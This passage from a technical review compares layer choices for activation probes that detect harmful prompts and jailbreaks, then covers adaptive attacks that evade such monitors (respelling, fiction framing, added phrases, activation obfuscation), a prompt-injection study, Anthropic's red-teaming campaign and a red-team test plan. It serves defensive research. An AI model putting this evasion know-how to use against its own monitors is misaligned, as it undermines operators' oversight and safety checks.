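The gain was largest on the jailbreak benchmark WildJailbreak, where F1 rose from 96.5 to 98.4. Mohammad and Bayazıt attribute this to jailbreaks revealing their intent gradually. This explanation is incomplete, because the intent is revealed over the words of a prompt, whereas HERALD's curve follows a single token through the layers. WildJailbreak also shares a source with the training data. On the 412 WildJailbreak prompts that differed most from the training data, HERALD's F1 fell to 95.7, but there is no single-layer result for comparison.

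### Does the change between layers matter?

The last row of the table suggests that the shape of the curve matters, because the raw scores did no better than one layer. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They questioned the usual practice of classifying prompts from a single layer and tested the alternatives on nine models (1 to 70 billion parameters) and seven safety benchmarks.

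All their main detectors read the last prompt token. One stacks the scores of linear probes from every layer. Another stacks scores along the line between the two class averages. A third is a neural network that reads the updates from each layer to the next. The fourth, Geometry-Lite, computes three kinds of score at every layer and condenses the curves into 39 numbers. The held-out column averages seven tests, each on a benchmark left out of training:

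| Detector | AUROC, familiar benchmarks | Detection at 3% false positives | Detection at 1% false positives | AUROC, held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 0.941 | 56.4% | 34.1% | 0.842 |
| Stacked class-average scores | 0.911 | 46.6% | 28.0% | 0.889 |
| Network on layer updates | 0.945 | 56.7% | 35.8% | 0.897 |
| Stacked linear probes | 0.954 | 64.1% | 38.5% | 0.889 |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 64.3% | 40.9% | 0.898 |

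On familiar benchmarks, stacking linear probes raised AUROC by only 0.013 but raised detection at 3% false positives by nearly 8 points. The calculation with correlated layers showed the same pattern. On the three hardest benchmarks, which draw more on real users and human labels, the advantage disappeared at the strictest threshold, 1% false positives. The best single layer detected 20.0% of harmful prompts, the stacked probes 18.7% and Geometry-Lite 20.6%.

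The gain on held-out benchmarks matters more to a builder. Stacked linear probes beat the best single layer on all seven, by 0.013 to 0.130. Some of this gain may come from avoiding a bad choice of layer. Sim and Park chose the single layer using the six training benchmarks, and a layer that does best on familiar data can do worse than its neighbours on new data. They don't report whether another single layer would have matched the stacked probes.

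Their probes also used the standard penalty setting, C = 1, which Shire and Kim found far too weak for harmful-prompt probes. Combining many overfitted probes can cancel some of their errors, so a single-layer probe with a better-tuned penalty might have narrowed the gap.

Sim and Park split Geometry-Lite's 39 numbers into groups to test whether the change between layers matters. The numbers that describe where the scores lie, such as the final score and the share of layers on the unsafe side, reached an AUROC of 0.954 on their own, compared with 0.900 for those that describe movement towards the unsafe side. Using both gave 0.955.

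This evidence is stronger than HERALD's because it covers more models and tests position and movement separately. Several of HERALD's seven numbers also describe position, and its advantage over the raw scores was only about a point. The network that reads whole updates transferred well, so the updates may contain useful information that a change in score doesn't capture. Still, a weighted sum of per-layer scores is a better starting point than a classifier of curve shapes.

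### Selecting neurons from every layer

Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, joined activations but kept only the most useful positions in each, which they call safety neurons. (Two of them also wrote *Agent Safety From Within*.) Their detector, SIREN, works in three steps:

1. Average each layer's activations over the tokens and train a linear probe with an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to zero. Keep the positions with the largest weights, until they account for a set share of the total.
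2. Multiply each layer's kept positions by (f − f_min)/(f_max − f_min), where f is the F1 score of that layer's probe on validation data. The worst layer gets a weight of 0 and the best a weight of 1.
3. Join the results and train a neural network on them.

On seven benchmarks of prompts and replies, SIREN averaged an F1 of 86.7 with Qwen3-4B, while the best single-layer linear probe, at a middle layer, reached about 79. This difference of nearly 8 points doesn't isolate the effect of reading more layers, because SIREN also replaces the linear probe with a neural network that has about 14 million trainable parameters. A fair baseline would be a similar network trained on the best single layer, but Jiao, Liu and colleagues don't report one.

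*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) suggests how such a baseline might score. It describes probes with 12.6 million parameters that read only the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Their F1 was 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on Aegis 2.0, two of the benchmarks used to test SIREN. With the same model, SIREN scored 83.8% and 82.9%. The comparison is rough because the two studies may have prepared the data and calculated F1 differently, but it suggests that much of SIREN's gain over linear probes comes from its larger classifier.

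Selecting neurons reduces the amount of data a detector needs. In Llama-3.2-1B, SIREN reached an F1 of 84.0 with 571 of about 32,700 neurons, compared with 85.7 with all of them. At two bytes per value, the selected activations take up 1.1 KB per token instead of 65 KB. This reduction matters more for a neural network that has to run on another machine than for a linear probe computed in place.

Weighting the layers added 1.3 points on average in the two models tested. Nearly half of that gain came from one benchmark, OpenAI Moderation, so the gain may not carry over to other data.

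### When extra layers risk overfitting

Joining 32 layers gives the probe 32 times as many weights but no more labelled prompts. A probe on one layer can already fit 450 training prompts perfectly, as the section on layer sweeps explained, so the regularization penalty has to prevent overfitting. Joining layers weakens that penalty unless the builder adjusts it.

To see why, suppose k layers held identical activations. The fit could divide a single-layer probe's weights w equally among them, giving each layer w/k, and produce exactly the same scores. The penalty would fall from ½‖w‖² to

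k × ½‖w/k‖² = ½‖w‖²/k

With the same C, the penalty on 32 identical layers would be 32 times weaker than on one, and dividing C by 32 would restore it. Real layers are only partly redundant, so the right divisor is between 1 and 32, and the builder should search over smaller values of C than for a single layer. If the best value for one layer is 0.001, the search for 32 layers should go down to at least 0.00003. The builder should also standardise each layer separately so that the penalty is equally strong on all of them.

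When Mohammad and Bayazıt removed regularisation from the step in HERALD that finds the harm directions, average F1 on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 86.3 to 61.3.

The risk is greatest with a few hundred prompts or with training data from only a few sources. In Wu and Wei's study of true and false statements, an all-layer probe on a small model needed thousands of labels to get halfway to its best performance. Cunningham and colleagues had far more data than most builders will, and they used about a quarter of their training set because more didn't improve the probe.

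When the training prompts don't represent live traffic well, a simpler rule at each layer, such as one based on class averages, may transfer better than a linear probe. On Sim and Park's three hardest benchmarks, linear probes scored 2.80 for class separation on the training data, compared with 1.05 for class averages. On the held-out benchmark, the probes scored slightly lower than class averages, at 0.85 against 0.96. Part of the probes' drop is ordinary overfitting, because their training score comes from the prompts used to fit them.

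The same pattern appeared in detection. When one of those three benchmarks was held out, a version of Geometry-Lite that used only distances to the class averages had an AUROC of 0.837, compared with 0.821 for the full version. At a 5% false positive rate, the distance-only version detected 37.5% of harmful prompts and the full version detected 29.1%. A builder with limited data could therefore get better results from simple scores at several layers than from a larger probe on all of them.

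### Comparing the designs

The best single layer from the sweep is the baseline. The builder can compare it with a stack of about four layers, spread across the part of the model where sweep scores were high, and with a linear probe on all layers joined. The penalty has to be tuned separately for each. On a truncated monitor, all three should use only layers below the cut, or the comparison has to include the compute for the extra layers.

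In stacking, the second classifier should learn from scores on prompts that the per-layer probes weren't trained on, for instance by cross-validation. Otherwise, it gives too much weight to the layers whose probes overfitted most.

The comparison should use whole held-out datasets and the false positive rate planned for deployment. Suppose that, at 1% false positives on a new dataset, the single layer detects 52% of harmful prompts, the stack 58% and the joined probe 59%, with an error of ±4 points on each difference. The stack is clearly better than the single layer, but the joined probe is not clearly better than the stack, so the builder should use the stack, which has fewer layers to connect and check after each model update. If the stack had detected only 54%, the single layer would be the better choice.

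## Testing the choice against people who try to evade it

The layer that does best on a test set isn't necessarily the best against someone who keeps rewording a request until the detector misses it. Only a few studies have tested layers against such attackers. Their results give little reason to expect any single layer to resist evasion, and they better support backing up the probe with a different kind of detector.

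### Fixed collections and adaptive attacks

Most robustness tests use a fixed collection of past attacks, whose writers knew nothing about the new detector. An adaptive attacker uses knowledge of the particular detector. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that someone who sees how a defence responds, and revises the next attempt, can learn where it is weak. By the definition in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026), however, an attacker who rewrites a prompt only because the model refused it is still non-adaptive. The distinction matters in practice, since *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports breaking 12 well-known defences, fully or substantially, with attacks that adapted to each one.

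The layer that catches more of a fixed collection of harmful requests can do worse against people who try to evade it. Suppose a detector on layer 10 catches 95% of the collection and one on layer 18 catches 90%. Layer 10's misses all present the request as fiction, while layer 18's misses have nothing in common. An attacker who discovers layer 10's weakness can present every request as fiction, so the 95% no longer indicates how many the detector will catch. An attacker facing layer 18 has to find a new way past it for each request.

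*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports Google tests in which the ranking of two detectors reversed, though the detectors differed in type rather than layer. On attacks that used known jailbreaks, the selected probe missed 2.41%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same attacks, missed 8.74%. The researchers then had another model rewrite 431 attacks and checked that the rewritten prompts still drew harmful replies. The probe missed 42.46% of these and Flash missed 20.65%. The standard errors are about two percentage points, so the reversal isn't chance. Different thresholds don't easily explain it either, because the probe flagged more ordinary prompts than Flash (0.7% against 0.3%) but fewer harmless security questions (7% against 14%).

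Even the rewritten attacks were barely adaptive, because the rewriting model had only one try per prompt. It was limited to one because several rounds of feedback had worked no better than the same number of separate first tries. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. All their probes read the same middle layer, so we can't tell from the 42.46% miss rate whether a probe on another layer would have missed fewer attacks.

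### Are early layers easier to fool?

Early layers mostly represent words and phrasing, so changing the words should fool a detector that reads them. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, tested this on the 36-layer Qwen3-4B. Their target was prompt injection, here meaning attempts to make a customer-service assistant abandon its role. They trained a linear classifier at each layer, then altered the spelling of the attacks:

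| Layer | AUROC | Attacks caught after respelling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.888 | 13.3% |
| 24 | 0.993 | 100% |
| 36 | 0.892 | 100% |

The layer 24 detector also caught every attack under four other disguises. This is good evidence against using layer 1, but few builders would choose that layer. The result may not extend to layer 8 or 12. A detector that flags anything oddly spelled would also score 100%, so a builder repeating this test should include harmless prompts with the same odd spelling.

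Other kinds of rewording had the opposite effect. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues added short phrases to harmful prompts, measured detection at every layer of six models, and found no layer that was reliable against every phrase. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, early layers still detected most prompts with a phrase added at the start, while deep layers missed many of them. Phrases added at the end reduced detection most at intermediate layers. In Qwen3-4B, early layers detected prompts that opened by calling the content fictional, while the last layers mostly missed them.

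Those experiments used fixed edits. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, compared an early and a middle layer under an adaptive attack. They trained linear probes at layers 8 and 16 of two 32-layer chat models and set each threshold to flag 1% of 805 ordinary instructions. They also tested a separate guard model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each detector blocked:

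| Detector | Vicuna, plain | Vicuna, fixed attack | Vicuna, adaptive | Llama 2, plain | Llama 2, fixed attack | Llama 2, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, layer 8 | 21% | 0% | 0% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Probe, layer 16 | 89% | 22% | 0% | 94% | 93% | 49% |
| Guard model | 98% | 98% | 96% | 98% | 98% | 96% |

Monitoring layer 16 worked far better than monitoring layer 8 on plain requests to Vicuna, but the adaptive attack eliminated that advantage. On Llama 2, monitoring layer 16 still blocked about half of the attacks. A middle layer's resistance therefore depends on the model, so a builder can't infer it from someone else's results on a different one.

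The comparison is weaker evidence about early layers than it seems. The layer-8 probe performed poorly even before anyone attacked it, and it was better at telling two collections of harmless prompts apart than at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. A fairer test would start with probes at two layers that perform equally well on plain requests.

The guard model's lead is probably overstated. The attack checked the probes' scores at every step of its search but checked the guard model's only occasionally, because running the guard model took too much compute. A second type of attack succeeded against the guard model in 19% of attempts, compared with 3% for the first.

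*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested a layer-1 probe on a Llama model against attackers who knew about the probe. The test used the opening of the model's reply rather than the prompt. The probe caught every attack in two groups designed around its weaknesses, but only 65% of the attacks selected for a low probe score. So early layers are clearly vulnerable to some rewordings, but it is still a conjecture that they are worse than middle layers against an adaptive attacker.

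### Do late layers follow the decision to comply?

Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions. This suggests that a detector, especially at a late layer, could detect whether the model will refuse instead of whether the prompt is harmful.

Liu and colleagues report that rewording prompts to change their framing reduced the models' refusals by 41% but reduced the performance of mid-layer probes by only 6%. The middle layers evidently still carried information about harm when the models failed to refuse.

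Wen and colleagues located the decision more directly. When Qwen3-4B complied with an injection, they replaced the last prompt token's activation at one layer with the average from runs in which the model had resisted. Replacing it at any layer up to 18 had little effect. From layer 24 on, it made the model resist in 80% to 90% of cases. Across five models, the most effective layer was 63% to 91% of the way through the model.

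Yet layer 24, the most effective layer in Qwen3-4B, also had the best detection results of the three layers in the table. One likely reason is that the classifier's labels distinguished attacks from harmless questions rather than compliance from refusal. A late layer can hold both kinds of information, and the training labels determine which one the probe learns to use.

Wen and colleagues then tested the layer-24 detector against an attacker with full access to it. At a 5% false positive rate, its detection rate fell from 100% to 48%, and the model still complied with the injections. Reading the layer where compliance is easiest to change didn't protect the detector, because the attacker could lower its score without changing the model's decision. The same prompts lowered a separate text classifier's detection rate only from 62.5% to 60.0%. But that classifier was much weaker on ordinary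 tests, and the attacker wasn't trying to fool it.

The attack targeted only layer 24, so the claim that late layers are easier to evade is still a conjecture. Testing it would require running the same attack on a middle layer and on the last layer.

### Do several layers make evasion harder?

To evade a multi-layer probe, an attacker has to lower the combined score of several layers, and a change that lowers one layer's score may raise another's. Bailey and colleagues reported in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) that attackers with full access to a model could get harmful prompts past monitors that read many layers. Defenders have since made evasion harder in some tests, but no defender has ruled it out.

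To build their detector, Sentinel, Liu and colleagues first trained a small neural network on the last token's activations at each layer. They kept the layers that did well on their own and responded differently to the added phrases, which left five to eight layers per model. Sentinel is a small network that takes the activations from all of those layers as input.

In the adaptive test, the attacker knew the chosen layers, the detector's weights and its threshold. Every attack evaded a single-layer version of the detector, after an average of 13 search steps. At most 58% of attacks evaded the multi-layer version, even with up to 500 steps. Liu and colleagues found that changes that lowered the scores of early layers often raised the scores of deeper layers.

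This is the most direct support for reading several layers, but the false positive rate weakens it. Both versions used a threshold of 0.5 rather than thresholds that gave them equal false positive rates, and a detector that flags almost everything is hard to evade. On Labelled, a dataset of toxic and neutral text, Sentinel's accuracy was about 84% with each of the six models. The reported precision and recall imply that about 84% of the texts were harmful, so flagging every text would have given the same accuracy. They also imply that Sentinel flagged between 91% and 100% of the harmless texts. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, it detected only 5% to 26% of the harmful texts. Its harmless training examples were 1,000 cheerful descriptions of home life, which may explain why it flagged so much other harmless text.

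The 58% also comes from only one search method, and a better one could find prompts it missed. Liu and colleagues tried a second version of the attack that had to keep the activations close to those of a refused prompt, and it never succeeded. But that requirement makes the attack harder and an attacker has no reason to accept it, so the failure isn't evidence of extra robustness.

*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* instead uses a monitor that depends on a secret key, so attackers who know the method but not the key can practise only on a copy with a different key. The paper doesn't cover attackers who can query the real monitor. Users of a public service can often tell when it has blocked a prompt, so an operator shouldn't rely on secrecy alone.

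### Anthropic's red-teaming campaign

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports the largest human test of a detector that includes a probe. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack the probe cascade that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. An attack counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

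The table compares this with campaigns against three earlier systems. The intervals are standard 95% intervals for rare events and assume that attempts are independent:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per million attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| One classifier for whole exchanges | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32 |
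| Cascade of two models | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 21 |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

The probe cascade has the lowest success rate, but that rate is based on a single success, so the true rate is very uncertain. A result at least this favourable to the probe cascade would occur about 15% of the time if it were no better than the oldest system, and about 50% of the time if it were no better than the two-model cascade. The real uncertainty is even larger because one person's attempts tend to resemble each other.

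The campaigns also differed in the model being guarded, which changed from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5. Before the last two campaigns, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave participants sample questions with grading criteria. The paid participants weren't the strongest attackers available. Experts outside the programme found attacks on the two-model cascade that worked across all the questions, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

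These results can't isolate the effect of layer choice, because the campaign tested one probe with one set of layers, and the separate classifier also contributed to the final score. The comparison that varied the number of layers used a fixed collection of attacks. Repeating the campaign for each candidate layer would be impractical. If one layer allowed 5 high-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts and another allowed 10, reliably detecting the difference would take roughly 5 million attempts per layer, about 25 times as many as in this campaign.

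### A test plan for two or three candidates

A builder can compare layers with far fewer attempts by counting an event that is more common than a high-risk vulnerability. For example, testers could try to get a harmful reply to each of 100 requests, with at most 20 attempts per request and the probe as the model's only safeguard. If they succeed on 40 requests when the probe reads one layer and 25 when it reads another, the 15-point difference has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so it is probably real. If they succeed on only two and one, the result is almost no evidence about which layer is better. If they succeed on nearly every request with both layers, the builder can compare the number of attempts they needed.

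The candidates might be layers 14 and 18 from the earlier worked example, plus a stack of four layers, all with the same training data and readout. Testers should try as hard as they can to evade each candidate separately, because prompts written to evade layer 14 aren't adapted to layer 18. The same testers should spend equal time on every candidate, without knowing which is which. Because they will improve with practice, different testers should attack the candidates in different orders.

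The builder should set every threshold to give the same false positive rate on the operator's own traffic before the attacks begin. On a prompt set from a new source, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. Without this step, a probe can seem good at catching attacks because it flags too much. In Google's results, the linear moving-average probe missed only 14% of the rewritten attacks, a third as many as the selected probe, but it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn security conversations.

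Some of the harmless test prompts should be disguised in the same way as the attacks. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* tested Latent Guard on harmful and harmless requests with the same jailbreak wording around them. At its published threshold, Latent Guard performed close to chance on every model. On some models it missed most of the harmful requests, and on others it flagged most of the harmless ones. A test with only harmful requests would have made it look robust on the second group of models.

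Whichever layer wins, the operator should keep a second detector of a different kind, such as a guard model that reads the text. If the two detectors miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same attacks, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With misses of 30% and 20%, independent detectors would let through 6%. With ρ = 0.5, they would let through 15%. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that separate attacks on each detector can't supply this correlation, because the two sets of prompts differ. In their tests of seven combined safeguards, estimates from the separate parts were too optimistic about attacks and about false alarms. The estimated share of harmless prompts refused was 60%, and the measured share was 83%.

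The final round should therefore attack the complete system as the operator will deploy it. This also tests the software around the detectors, which matters because Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs could create effective jailbreaks. In a cascade, the operator can also run the guard model on a random sample of the prompts the probe passes, to see what the probe misses.

The builder should then retrain the probe on the successful attacks, together with harmless prompts in the same style so that it doesn't just learn the style. The builder should keep some testers' attacks out of training to check whether the improvement extends to other people's methods. The new data may change which layer is best, so the sweep is worth repeating. The testers should then attack the retrained detector again, since the attacks it has learned from are now a fixed collection too.
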